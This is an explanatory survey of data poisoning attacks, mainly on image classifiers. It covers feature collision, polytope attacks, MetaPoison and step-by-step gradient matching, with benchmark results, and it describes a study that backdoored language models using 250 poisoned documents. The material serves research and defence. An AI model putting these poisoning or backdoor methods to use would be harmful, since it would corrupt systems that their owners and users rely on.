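# Data poisoning of image classifiers, reinforcement learning agents, graph neural networks and recommender systems: what makes attacks succeed or fail

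## What a poisoning attack is and what it depends on

A data poisoning attack changes what a machine learning system learns by changing its training data. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to fit a collection of records. Image classifiers learn from labelled photographs, graph neural networks from items and the links between them, and recommender systems from ratings and clicks. A reinforcement learning agent tries actions and learns from the rewards it receives. Someone who can add or alter some of these records can influence the model without touching its code. The added or altered records are called poisons, and the model trained on them is called the victim.

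Poisoning attacks are older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first ones in its taxonomy to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes the spam attack, which targeted SpamBayes, a filter that scored emails by their words. The attacker filled messages with words from ordinary correspondence. Once those messages entered the training set labelled as spam, the filter gave legitimate mail higher spam scores. The attacker could take the words from the victim's mail if they had seen some of it, or from a dictionary if they had not.

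Poisoning differs from evasion, in which the attacker leaves training alone and alters an input to a trained model. The altered input is called an adversarial example, such as a photograph with a faint pattern of noise that makes the classifier mislabel it. Poisoning changes the model itself, so it can cause errors on unaltered photographs.

### Goals and knowledge

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants to cause one chosen outcome, such as making the victim model classify a particular stop sign as a speed limit sign, while leaving its other behaviour normal. Overall accuracy hardly changes, so ordinary testing does not expose the attack. An availability attack lowers performance in general. It is also called indiscriminate poisoning, the term used in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers.

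A backdoor attack is a targeted attack whose effect appears only when the input contains a trigger. The attacker adds the trigger, such as a small sticker, to some training images and labels those images with the class they want the model to predict. The trained model then associates the sticker with that label and behaves normally without it. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the test inputs.

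Any of these attacks can also be a clean-label attack, in which the altered examples keep labels that a human would call correct. This restriction matters when the victim or a contractor checks or assigns the labels. Someone checking them would reject a stop sign labelled "speed limit" but might accept a correctly labelled speed-limit sign with imperceptibly altered pixels.

Attackers' knowledge varies just as much. A white-box attacker knows the victim's model and training procedure, and usually the clean data too. Few real attackers know all this, but assuming they do gives a worst case for testing defences. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and typically trains a surrogate model, a stand-in for the victim, on similar data. The attacker makes poisons that work on the surrogate and hopes they transfer to the victim. Definitions of "black-box" differ. NIST reserves the term for attackers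 with minimal knowledge and uses "grey-box" for the range between that and white-box, whereas Cinà and colleagues count the surrogate method as black-box even though it assumes partial knowledge of the data or the model. Two success rates reported as "black-box" may therefore rest on quite different assumptions.

Cinà and colleagues point out that several targeted attacks on images assume the attacker has the exact test image. The researchers optimise the poisons for that image and measure success on it, so the attack may not work on another photograph of the same object in different light.

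### The two-level problem

Making good poisons is an optimisation problem with another one inside it. Let D be the clean training data, P the poisons, and C the set of poisons that the poisoning budget allows. The budget is the limit on what the attacker may change. The victim looks for parameters θ that make its training loss T small; T measures how badly the model fits its data. The attacker has a different loss, A, which is small when the finished model does what they want. The problem is then:

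min over P ∈ C of A(θ′(P)), subject to θ′(P) ∈ argmin over θ of T(θ; D ∪ P)

In words, the attacker chooses poisons to minimise their own loss, measured on the model that the victim obtains by minimising training loss on clean and poisoned data together. (If the attacker alters existing records instead of adding new ones, D excludes the originals.)

The types of attack differ in A. For a targeted attack, A is the model's loss on the target, computed with the attacker's chosen label as the correct one. For an availability attack, A is the negative of the model's loss on clean examples, so minimising A increases errors. For a backdoor attack, A is the loss on inputs that carry the trigger, usually plus the ordinary loss on clean inputs so that the model still appears to work normally. Many targeted attackers also add this clean-input loss. Cinà and colleagues combine these objectives in a single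 formula with two weights, one on the model's performance on clean data and one on the inputs the attacker has singled out.

### A classifier with two means

The problem can be solved by hand for a very small classifier that assigns each number to whichever of two classes has the nearer mean. Training only requires computing the two means, so the inner problem has an exact solution. Class A has 99 training points with mean 0 and class B has mean 10, so the boundary is at 5, halfway between them. The attacker can add points at 10 labelled A, and wants the classifier to label a target on B's side of the boundary as A.

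With k poisons, the mean of A becomes 10k/(99 + k), and the boundary moves to 5 + 5k/(99 + k). A target at 6 is classified as A when 5k/(99 + k) exceeds 1, which requires k to be above 24.75, so the attacker needs 25 poisons. A target at 5.1 needs only 3, and a target at 9 needs 397.

Now suppose class A has 990 clean points. The target at 6 then needs 248 poisons, because each additional clean point reduces how far a poison can move the mean. For this target, poisons must make up more than a fifth of all points labelled A, however large the class is.

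The limits on which points an attacker can add matter as much as the distance. For the target at 6 in the smaller dataset, an attacker who could add points at 100 would need 3 poisons instead of 25, since each one adds ten times as much to the sum. An attacker restricted to points at 4, which already lie on A's side of the boundary and so pass as correctly labelled, would need 100. In every version, moving the boundary past 6 also puts every input between 5 and 6 on A's side, so the attacker cannot change how this classifier labels the target alone.

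### Why deep networks make it hard

For a deep neural network, θ′(P) can't be written as a formula. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the attacker's loss depends on the poisons only through the trained model. To decide whether one pixel of one poison should be lighter or darker, the attacker has to know how the change would affect the whole training run. Retraining the network for each candidate change is infeasible when each image has thousands of pixel values.

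The attacker can use a shortcut if the trained model is at an exact minimum of the training loss. Differentiating the equations that define the minimum shows how it shifts as the poisons change. Early attacks on simpler models worked this way. The method requires inverting the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. According to Cinà and colleagues, the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of parameters, and the memory with the square. For a network of ten million parameters, the matrix would have 10¹⁴ entries.

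The alternative is to treat training as one long computation and differentiate backwards through its steps, but this can take too much memory. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) estimate that the naive version would have to store terabytes even for MNIST, a small collection of handwritten digits. They also found that the derivatives of standard training routines are often infinite and generally useless as a guide, because the result of training does not respond smoothly to changes in the set-up. Training also starts from random parameters, so poisons that succeed in one run may fail in the next.

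Most attackers therefore simplify the problem. In feature collision, they make poisons resemble the target in the network's internal representation. In gradient matching, they design poisons so that training on them moves the parameters in the direction the attacker wants. Goldblum and colleagues regard feature collision as a heuristic for the two-level problem, but gradient matching as one of the methods that address it directly.

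The full problem has since become easier to solve. Engstrom and colleagues compute exact derivatives for models with billions of parameters by saving a few checkpoints and replaying training from them, so storage grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. They also modify the training routine so that its result responds more smoothly. With this method they lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, from 92% to 78%, whereas the best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91%. Some of the resilience that deep networks showed against older availability attacks was evidently due to the attackers' poor optimisation, so a weak result from an approximate attack is poor evidence that a stronger one would fail.

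### Features that decide the outcome

The two-level problem has the same form for images, rewards, graphs and ratings, but applications differ in how much an attacker can do, starting with which records they can write. Anyone can post photographs where a web crawler may collect them, but somebody else may assign the labels. A recommender system takes ratings from anyone who opens an account, so an attacker can create entire fake users. In reinforcement learning, the attacker may be able to change a reward after the agent has acted, and in a graph they may be able to add a link but not alter the item it connects to.

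Applications also differ in how far one record affects other predictions. In the two-means classifier, each poisoned record shifts the only boundary. Deep networks are more flexible. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) stresses that they can memorise odd or poisoned records without doing noticeably worse on normal ones. This helps a targeted attacker but makes general damage harder to cause. A graph neural network computes its prediction for an item partly from the item's neighbours, so a false link directly affects that prediction. In reinforcement learning, a false reward can change the agent's estimate of every action that led up to it.

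In the worked example, the attack needed either 3 poisons or 25, depending on the target's distance from a decision boundary. Something similar happens in real networks. Xu and colleagues ran gradient matching against 100 test images of planes from CIFAR-10, trying to get each image classified as each of the nine other classes, with eight trials per attempt and a budget of 1% of the training data. The attack success rate, the share of trials in which the victim gave the attacker's chosen label, averaged 78.94% but varied widely across the 900 pairs of image and class. The attack worked every time for 58.67% of the pairs and less than 40% of the time for 17.44%. Images whose predicted class had wavered during clean training, a sign that they lie near a boundary, tended to be easier targets.

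Those were white-box attacks, and knowing how the victim is trained helps an attacker a great deal. The same paper uses that setting because performance drops severely when the attacker has to rely on a surrogate. Cinà and colleagues report that attacks transfer better when the surrogate and the victim are of similar complexity, so the attacker needs some idea of what the victim is. How much an attacker can find out differs between applications. Many image classifiers, for example, start from one of a handful of public networks that anyone can download.

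Finally, some attackers can react during learning. An attacker who intercepts a reinforcement learning agent's rewards can watch each decision and choose the next change accordingly, whereas someone who plants images in a dataset has to commit to them before training starts. Goldblum and colleagues cite an attack of this kind on bandits, which are simple learners that choose repeatedly among a few options. The attacker adjusts the reward after each choice until the learner prefers a bad option. Such an attack is closer to a problem of control over time, and the two-level formula above does not capture it because the formula uses a single set of poisons fixed in advance.

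### Why budgets do not compare

Researchers state an attacker's budget as a number of records, a share of the data or a total size of change. The strength of a 1% attack on a recommender system can't usefully be compared with that of a 1% attack on an image classifier, because the records are so different. A 1% budget on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 is 500 photographs, which in a clean-label attack the attacker may alter only imperceptibly. In reinforcement learning, a reward is a single number, but an attacker may be free to change it at every step. Changing one edge in a graph alters what two nodes, and through them their neighbours, contribute to the computation. A fake account in a recommender system can carry a single rating or hundreds. Opening an account takes minutes, but getting 500 chosen pictures into someone else's dataset may be impossible.

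Even within one application, the choice of unit can change the conclusion. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens (the word fragments that such models process), made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack therefore seems to get easier as models grow if the poison is measured as a share of the training data, but its difficulty stays the same if the poison is measured as a number of documents.

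The two-means classifier behaves in the opposite way, since the attack needs a fixed share of the data and the number of poisons therefore grows with the dataset. This is probably because clean points in class A directly counteract the poisons, whereas clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test that explanation. Clean data does have some effect, because they found that further training on it alone slowly weakened a second backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German.

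## How targeted attacks on image classifiers are made

In a deep image classifier, all the layers except the last turn an image into a list of numbers called its features. The last layer divides the space of possible features among the classes, using linear boundaries. Training can therefore move an image's features as well as the boundaries, whereas in the two-means classifier it could move only the boundary. How an attacker makes poisons depends mainly on which layers the victim trains on the poisoned data.

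In a common form of transfer learning, the victim freezes a downloaded public network as a feature extractor and trains only a new final layer on a small collection of their own images. Because the extractor stays fixed, an attacker with a copy of it can compute exactly where each poison will lie in feature space. A victim who trains from scratch starts with random parameters and adjusts every layer, so the final features do not yet exist when the attacker makes the poisons. End-to-end fine-tuning falls between the two, since the victim starts from a pretrained network but continues training all its layers.

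All the attacks in this section are clean-label attacks. For example, to make the classifier label a particular test image of a frog (the target) as a ship, the attacker slightly alters training images of ships. The success rates below come from the original experiments, which used different datasets, budgets and limits on pixel changes, so they can't be used to rank the methods. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) later introduced a standard benchmark for ranking them.

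### Feature collision

The simplest attack on a frozen extractor makes a poison that looks like a ship to a person but has almost the same features as the target frog. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, called this a feature collision. Let f be the extractor, t the target and b an ordinary picture of a ship, the base image. The poison p is then:

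p = argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term measures how far the poison's features are from the target's, the second measures how far its pixels are from the base image's, and β sets the balance between them. The algorithm starts from the base image and alternates between a gradient step that brings the features closer to the target's and a step that moves the pixels back towards the base image's. Both terms can be small at once because f is so nonlinear that tiny changes to many pixels can move the features a long way.

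The poison looks like a ship, so a labeller labels it "ship". When the victim fits the final layer, the boundary has to rotate to put the poison on the ship side, and the target usually ends up there too because it lies at almost the same point as the poison.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They froze the network and trained a new final layer to tell dogs from fish. They ran the attack 1,099 times, with a different target and a single poison each time, and it always succeeded. Accuracy on other test images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, although the boundary rotated by an average of 23 degrees. The small training set helped, because the final layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images to fit, so it could classify all of them correctly, including the poison.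 They warn that a perfect success rate is not generally possible in transfer learning.

The attacker needs the extractor's parameters but not the victim's training data. The computation is light, taking at most 1,000 optimisation steps on one image in the InceptionV3 experiment.

### Surrounding the target

An attacker who doesn't know which feature extractor the victim uses has to create the feature collision using surrogate networks. Different networks map images to different features, so a poison that matches the target in the surrogate's feature space may be some distance from it in the victim's. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, proposed surrounding the target with several poisons in feature space instead.

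A small example shows why this helps. Suppose the victim's extractor produces only two features, x and y. The clean training set contains two ships, at (3, 2) and (3, −2), and one frog, at (−1, 0). The target, another frog at (0, 0), is not in the training set. The final layer picks the straight boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes, as a linear support vector machine does. The attacker adds altered but correctly labelled pictures of ships at various points.

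| Poisons labelled "ship" | Boundary after training | Class given to the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | x = 1 | Frog |
| One at (0, 0) | x = −0.5 | Ship |
| One at (0, 2) | 4x + 3y = 1 | Frog |
| Two, at (0, 2) and (0, −2) | x = −0.5 | Ship |

The poison at (0, 0) is a perfect collision. The lone poison at (0, 2) represents a collision that worked on the surrogate but is two units away from the target in the victim's features. The boundary tilts so that this poison falls among the ships, and the target stays with the frogs. Adding a second poison on the opposite side makes the attack succeed, because no straight line can separate the two poisons from the target between them. This works even though both poisons are farther from the target than the training frog is.

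The pair also tolerates larger vertical errors. If the victim's extractor shifts a single collision up or down by more than 1 unit, the attack fails, but a pair shifted together fails only beyond 3 units. A shift of more than 1 unit to the right, towards the clean ships, defeats either version.

Zhu and colleagues proved the general rule. Every linear classifier that gives all the poisons a certain label will also give it to the target if, and only if, the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, with no negative weights and a total weight of one. The set of all such averages is a convex polytope, the shape with the poisons at its corners, which gives the attack its name, Convex Polytope. With surrogate extractors fᵢ and poisons pⱼ, the attacker solves:

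min over pⱼ and cᵢⱼ of Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ fᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖²

The weights cᵢⱼ are at least zero and sum to one for each surrogate, and no pixel may change by more than a limit ε. The algorithm alternates between finding the best weights for the current poisons and taking one gradient step on the poisons, then clips any pixel change that exceeds ε. Each surrogate has its own weights, so no single poison has to match the target in any surrogate. This looser requirement also makes the poisons less conspicuous than collisions across many surrogates, which tended to leave visible traces of the target, such as a fish's tail in a picture of a hook.

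The polytope formed by five poisons has at most four dimensions, whereas real feature spaces have hundreds or thousands. In an unfamiliar extractor, the target will therefore typically lie near the polytope rather than inside it, but the attack can still succeed. If the attack tolerates an error of size ρ, a collision succeeds when the target is within ρ of a poison, while a polytope attack succeeds when the target is within ρ of any point of the polytope.

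In 2019, Zhu and colleagues reported success rates of over 50% on CIFAR-10 with five poisons among 500 fine-tuning images. The attacker didn't need access to the victim's model but did need similar training data to train 18 surrogate networks. While making the poisons, Zhu and colleagues used dropout to randomly switch off parts of each surrogate, which approximates having many more networks.

### Centring the poisons

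Convex Polytope's loss reaches zero once the target is just inside the polytope, so the algorithm does not move the target further in. In the two-feature example, poisons at (0, 3.5) and (0, −0.5) give zero loss, with weights of 1/8 and 7/8, but an upward shift of more than 1.5 units now defeats the attack. The attacker cannot know which way the victim's features will shift, so placing the target in the middle is safest.

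In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) centred the target among the poisons by giving each of the k poisons a fixed weight of 1/k. The attacker then minimises the distance between the target's features and the average of the poisons' features, though individual poisons may still be far from the target. To check that centring caused the improvement, they also tried nine sets of fixed but unequal weights. The attack generally succeeded more often when the weights were more even, especially on architectures absent from the surrogates.

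Fixing the weights also removes the slowest part of the computation. With 18 surrogates, 4,000 iterations took Aghakhani and colleagues an average of 1,002 minutes for Convex Polytope and 47 minutes for the basic version of Bullseye Polytope. A version that averages over several dropout draws took longer, but its success rate was higher than Convex Polytope's by an average of 7.44 percentage points on frozen extractors and 26.75 points in end-to-end fine-tuning. Most of their experiments assumed that the attacker had the victim extractor's training data. When the surrogates' training data did not overlap with it, both attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time.

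An attacker may not have the exact test image. They also partly solved this problem by aiming the poisons at the average features of five photographs of a car taken from different angles. The classifier then mislabeled almost half of the unseen views, more than 16 percentage points above the rate when the poisons were aimed at one photograph.

### Why collisions fade when the features change

A feature collision exploits a mistake in the feature extractor, such as giving a picture of a ship the features of a frog. If the victim trains the extractor too, training can correct the mistake. Shafahi and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned all the layers of a small pretrained network on data containing one poisoned image. The early layers changed so that the poisoned image's features moved back to those of its own class. The final layer's decision boundary hardly moved, and the target kept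 its correct label.

To make the attack work, Poison Frogs overlaid a faint copy of the target image, at 30% opacity, on each base image before optimising it. This watermark gave the poisons and the target shared features that the network could not easily separate. The attack also needed about 50 poisons, made from different base images, to get the network to label a bird as a dog about 60% of the time. Training on these poisons moved the bird's features into the dog class and left the decision boundary almost unchanged.

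Zhu and colleagues had the same difficulty with their polytope attack. In end-to-end training, surrounding the target with poison images in the last layer's feature space almost never worked. Surrounding it in several layers at once raised the success rate above 60% on architectures that were among the surrogates.

Both groups started from pretrained victims, whose features already resembled the surrogate's. A network trained from random parameters forms its features while learning to classify the poisons as ships, and nothing makes it reproduce the surrogate's mistake. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) found that feature-collision poisons never succeeded against networks trained from scratch, at any budget they tried. An attacker targeting such a network has to influence how training proceeds.

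### MetaPoison: looking a few steps ahead

Differentiating through an entire training run was impractical in 2020, so Huang and colleagues differentiated through two steps of it. In the notation of the two-level problem, T is the victim's training loss and A is the attacker's. From parameters θ₀, with a learning rate α, the attacker computes:

θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇T(θ₀; D ∪ P)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇T(θ₁; D ∪ P)

The attacker then changes the pixels of P to lower A(θ₂), differentiating back through both steps. The resulting poisons push the parameters slightly towards misclassifying the target whenever the victim trains on them. Even after optimisation, two steps of training were not enough, on average, to make the surrogates misclassify the target, but the effect built up over the thousands of steps in a full training run.

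The poisons have to work whatever the network's random initial parameters and at any stage of training. Huang and colleagues therefore used 24 surrogates, each at a different point in its training, and averaged the attacker's loss over all of them. After every update to the poisons, each surrogate trained for one more epoch (a pass through the data) on clean images, and any surrogate that had finished training restarted with new random parameters. Poisons made on a single surrogate were ineffective because they suited only that network at that moment.

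This attack was the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images poisoned, it succeeded 40–90% of the time, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. As the features formed during training, the target gradually moved towards the poisons' class in feature space, but the poisons did not collide with it.

Making 500 poisons took about 6 GPU-hours. The attacker needs the clean training data or something close to it, because the look-ahead steps use both clean and poisoned images. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim model's random starting point or the order of its training images, and doesn't always need to know its architecture. Huang and colleagues uploaded poisoned data to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its models and training methods, and succeeded more than 15% of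 the time with as little as 0.5% of the images poisoned.

### Gradient matching

In a clean-label attack, the attacker cannot add the target image to the training set with the wrong label, such as "ship", which would teach the victim model that label directly. But the mislabelled target would affect training only through its gradient, the direction in which it pushes the model's parameters. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses correctly labelled images made so that together they push the parameters in nearly the same direction.

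Let a = ∇A(θ) be the gradient of the attacker's loss, and let g be the gradient of the training loss. A small training step of size α changes the parameters by −αg, which changes the attacker's loss by about −α(a · g). The attacker's loss therefore falls whenever a · g is positive, which means that the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. The attacker can affect only the poisons' share of g. If q is the sum of the poisons' gradients, the attacker minimises:

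B = 1 − (a · q) / (‖a‖ ‖q‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. B is 0 when they point in the same direction, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction because the size of the gradients varies greatly during training, and no set of poisons could match it throughout.

The algorithm has these steps:

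1. Take a network trained on clean data, keep its parameters fixed and compute a.
2. Choose images from the class the attacker wants the target to receive, and add a random perturbation to each, within the limit ε on pixel changes.
3. Randomly shift, crop and sometimes flip the perturbed images, as the victim's training routine is likely to do.
4. Compute B and its derivative with respect to every perturbation.
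5. Update the perturbations to lower B, and clip them to the limit.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 250 updates, then start again from new random perturbations. After eight such runs, keep the set with the lowest B.

In one test on CIFAR-10, poisons made without the third step succeeded every time against a victim that used its images unaltered, but only 32.5% of the time against one that cropped and flipped them. Including the step raised the success rate against the second victim to 91.25%.

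Geiping and colleagues proved that if the gradients stay aligned and the victim's steps are small enough, ordinary training lowers the attacker's loss at every step. The first condition may not hold, because the attacker aligns the gradients for one set of parameters and the victim passes through many others, so they measured the alignment while a victim trained. With poisoned data it stayed positive throughout, whereas with clean data it started positive and then turned negative, as expected when a network is learning to recognise frogs.

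They also compared objectives by replacing only B and keeping the rest of their procedure. Against ResNet-18, an 18-layer network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, the Bullseye objective 3.75% and feature collision 1.25%. Against a six-layer network, with twice the limit on pixel changes, the figures were 86.25%, 78.75% and 52.5%. Collisions can evidently survive training from scratch in a shallow network, probably because it has less capacity to separate the poisons from the target.

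Gradient matching takes far less compute than MetaPoison on large datasets because it processes only the poisons and needs only one trained network. Geiping and colleagues poisoned ImageNet in under four GPU-hours and estimated that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 GPU-days on the same hardware. They altered 0.05% of the images, changing each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels, and a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the poisoned dataset misclassified the target 80% of the time.

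In the main experiments, the attacker knew the victim's architecture but not its starting parameters, the order of its data or the rest of its training set. The attacker can take the fixed parameters from a pretrained network on the internet, so they don't have to train an ImageNet classifier. Geiping and colleagues also tested one set of poisons on Cloud AutoML without knowing the architecture. The attacker's label was among the model's five most likely labels in all five runs, but ranked first in only one.

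## When targeted attacks on image classifiers succeed

In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested how much the original success rates depended on experimental conditions. They reproduced several of the attacks under roughly their original conditions, then changed one condition at a time. They averaged each result over 100 trials, choosing the target and the images to alter at random each time. The original CIFAR-10 experiments used 30 trials for feature collision and 50 for Convex Polytope, mostly with a single pair of classes.

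The reproduced feature-collision attack used 50 poisoned images against a small variant of AlexNet, an older network, and the victim fine-tuned all its layers. The Convex Polytope attack used five poisoned images against a ResNet-18, and the victim trained only the final layer, on 500 images. In both cases the attacker had a copy of the victim's pretrained network.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
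|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 92% | 88% |
| Pretraining with data augmentation, Adam optimiser | 42% | 37% |
| Pretraining with data augmentation, stochastic gradient descent | 51% | 12% |
| ResNet-18 as victim | 4% | 88% (no change) |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 | 7% | 80% |
| Victim's architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% |
| Target image mirrored | 7% | 40% |

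Data augmentation, the standard practice of training on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images, more than halved both success rates. It also raised the AlexNet variant's accuracy on clean images from 74% to at least 82%, so the original attack was tested on a rather poor classifier.

The effect of the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, is less clear. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that networks trained with stochastic gradient descent are significantly harder to poison than those trained with Adam. Their results support this for the Convex Polytope attack, whose success rate fell from 37% with Adam to 12% (19% in the paper's text) with stochastic gradient descent. But when data augmentation was added to both, the feature collision attack succeeded slightly more often against stochastic gradient descent.

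Feature collision originally had no fixed limit on pixel changes, and some of its "clean-label" poisons no longer looked like their class, including one cat that was unrecognisable. When pixel changes were limited to 8 brightness levels, the attack nearly always failed. Convex Polytope originally allowed changes of up to 25.5 levels, and its success rate fell only slightly under the limit of 8.

Mirroring the target image reduced feature collision's success rate to 7%, and photographing a real object from a new angle changes the image more than mirroring does. Aghakhani and colleagues aimed their attack at several photographs of the target at once, which only partly removed this dependence on the exact test image.

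### A common test

Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a benchmark that keeps these conditions the same for every attack. No pixel may change by more than 8 levels, and victim models are trained with data augmentation and stochastic gradient descent.

In the transfer-learning test, the victim pretrains a network on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, freezes it, and trains a new final layer on 2,500 images from CIFAR-10. The attacker alters 25 of these images, using a ResNet-18 extractor. The victim uses the same extractor in the white-box version and a different architecture, either VGG11 or MobileNetV2, in the black-box version. In the from-scratch test, the attacker alters 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and the score is the average over victims of all three architectures.

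| Attack | Known frozen extractor | Unknown frozen extractor | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | Not tested | Not tested | 26% |

The paper's appendix gives somewhat lower transfer-learning figures for feature collision and Convex Polytope, but the attacks rank in the same order. Centring the poisons around the target evidently helps a lot when the attacker knows the feature extractor, but hardly at all otherwise.

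The black-box rates are low partly because the attacker used a single surrogate. In another experiment, with 250 poisons among the 2,500 images, feature collision succeeded against unknown extractors 17% of the time when the attacker used one architecture and 69% when they used several. But 250 poisons is a very large budget, equal to all the images of one class. With 50 poisons, using several architectures raised the rate only from 7% to 19.5%.

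The CIFAR-10 ranking didn't hold on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. With 250 poisons, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of trials and gradient matching in 32% against networks trained from scratch with the architecture the attacker had prepared for. Each attack had only 25 trials, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the difference between the two could be chance. But Bullseye Polytope clearly can work against a network trained from scratch, despite its 2.3% success rate on CIFAR-10.

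### Why gradient matching scores 26% or 79%

In the September 2026 revision of their paper, Xu and colleagues also poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and trained the victim models from scratch. Yet gradient matching had an average success rate of 78.94% over their 900 attacks on images of planes.

The victim's architecture explains part of the difference. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the victim always used a ResNet-18, and the attacker knew this. In the benchmark, the attacker prepared only for ResNet-18, but the 26% is an average over three victim architectures: 45% for ResNet-18, 25% for MobileNetV2 and 8% for VGG11. Comparing only the ResNet-18 results reduces the gap from 53 percentage points to 34.

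Training length also differed, with 200 epochs in the benchmark and 40 in Xu and colleagues' study. The benchmark limited pixel changes to 8 levels, but Xu and colleagues do not state their limit. Neither study varied training length or the pixel limit for gradient matching, so it is unknown how much of the remaining gap each factor explains.

The choice of planes as targets probably doesn't explain the difference from the benchmark, which drew targets from all ten classes. Planes were among the hardest targets in Xu and colleagues' comparison of classes. Even with the label that worked best against planes, the attack succeeded only 74% of the time, compared with 84% to 99% for each of the other classes with the label that worked best against it.

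### Which images are easy to poison

Xu and colleagues argue that an average over random targets hides how much the targets differ. They propose predicting a target's difficulty from clean training alone, using a measure called ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA). It is the share of checks during clean training in which the network classifies the target correctly:

EPA = (1/MN) Σₘ Σₙ 1[fₘₙ(t) = y]

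Here t is the target, y its correct label, and fₘₙ the network from training run m after epoch n. The bracket equals 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 100 runs of 40 epochs, so each image's EPA summarises 4,000 predictions. One picture of a car had an EPA of 0.9988, and attacks on it succeeded 22% of the time. Another had an EPA of 0.6775, and attacks on it succeeded 90% of the time. A third had an EPA of 0.0275 and a success rate of 99%.

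They then took the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class, and attacked each image with all nine wrong labels. For planes, gradient matching succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high-EPA images and 93.83% on the low-EPA ones.

Even clean networks usually misclassify some low-EPA images, including the third car, which they got wrong more than 97% of the time. If a clean network already gives an image the attacker's label, the attack counts as a success even if the poisoning had no effect. Xu and colleagues found that clean networks already gave the attacker's label in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and label across the ten classes. They removed these combinations from a later analysis, but do not say that they removed them from the comparison above.

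A rough calculation suggests that these free successes add little to the gap. If all 1,135 belong to low-EPA images, they make up about a quarter of the 4,500 low-EPA combinations. If the same share applies to planes, removing the free successes lowers the success rate on low-EPA planes from 93.83% to about 92%, still far above 47.28%.

Two further tests also found that targets with lower EPA were easier to poison. In transfer learning, Xu and colleagues used only targets that every clean network classified correctly at the end of training. Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 94.7% of the low-EPA targets and 49.8% of the high-EPA ones, while feature collision succeeded on 28.4% and 1.2%, respectively. For gradient matching, they compared images of planes that clean networks classified with more than 98% confidence by the end of training. Planes with an average EPA of 0.925 were misclassified as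 birds in 90.5% of trials, compared with 46.8% for planes with an average EPA of 0.9955. Final confidence did not predict this difference, so an image's training history contains information missing from the finished network's output.

On randomly chosen targets, however, EPA was a weak predictor. Across 200 random planes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was −0.144, so a straight-line relationship would account for about 2% of the variation. For Bullseye Polytope the correlation was −0.511, which would account for about 26%.

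The most likely explanation is that attacks become much harder near the top of the EPA scale, while difficulty barely changes below it. Against a VGG-13 network, for example, gradient matching with one label succeeded in 9% of trials for high-EPA targets, 97% for medium-EPA targets and 100% for low-EPA targets. A correlation coefficient describes this pattern poorly. EPA therefore seems useful for finding the few most resistant images, but not for ranking the rest.

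EPA failed to predict which images were easier to attack on TinyImageNet. With one of the two labels tested, gradient matching succeeded 66% of the time on high-EPA images, 84% on medium-EPA images and 25% on low-EPA images, although the low-EPA images should have been the easiest to attack. Xu and colleagues think the networks had learned too little from 500 images per class for their predictions during training to be informative. They also used only eight clean runs for this dataset instead of 100, which would make the scores noisier.

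Where EPA does separate easy targets from hard ones, adding more poisons does not eliminate the difference in success rates. In a test of ten high-EPA and ten low-EPA images from CIFAR-10, raising the budget from 1% to 5% increased success on the high-EPA images only from 64% to 73%. The attack already succeeded 70% of the time on the low-EPA images with a budget of 0.1%.

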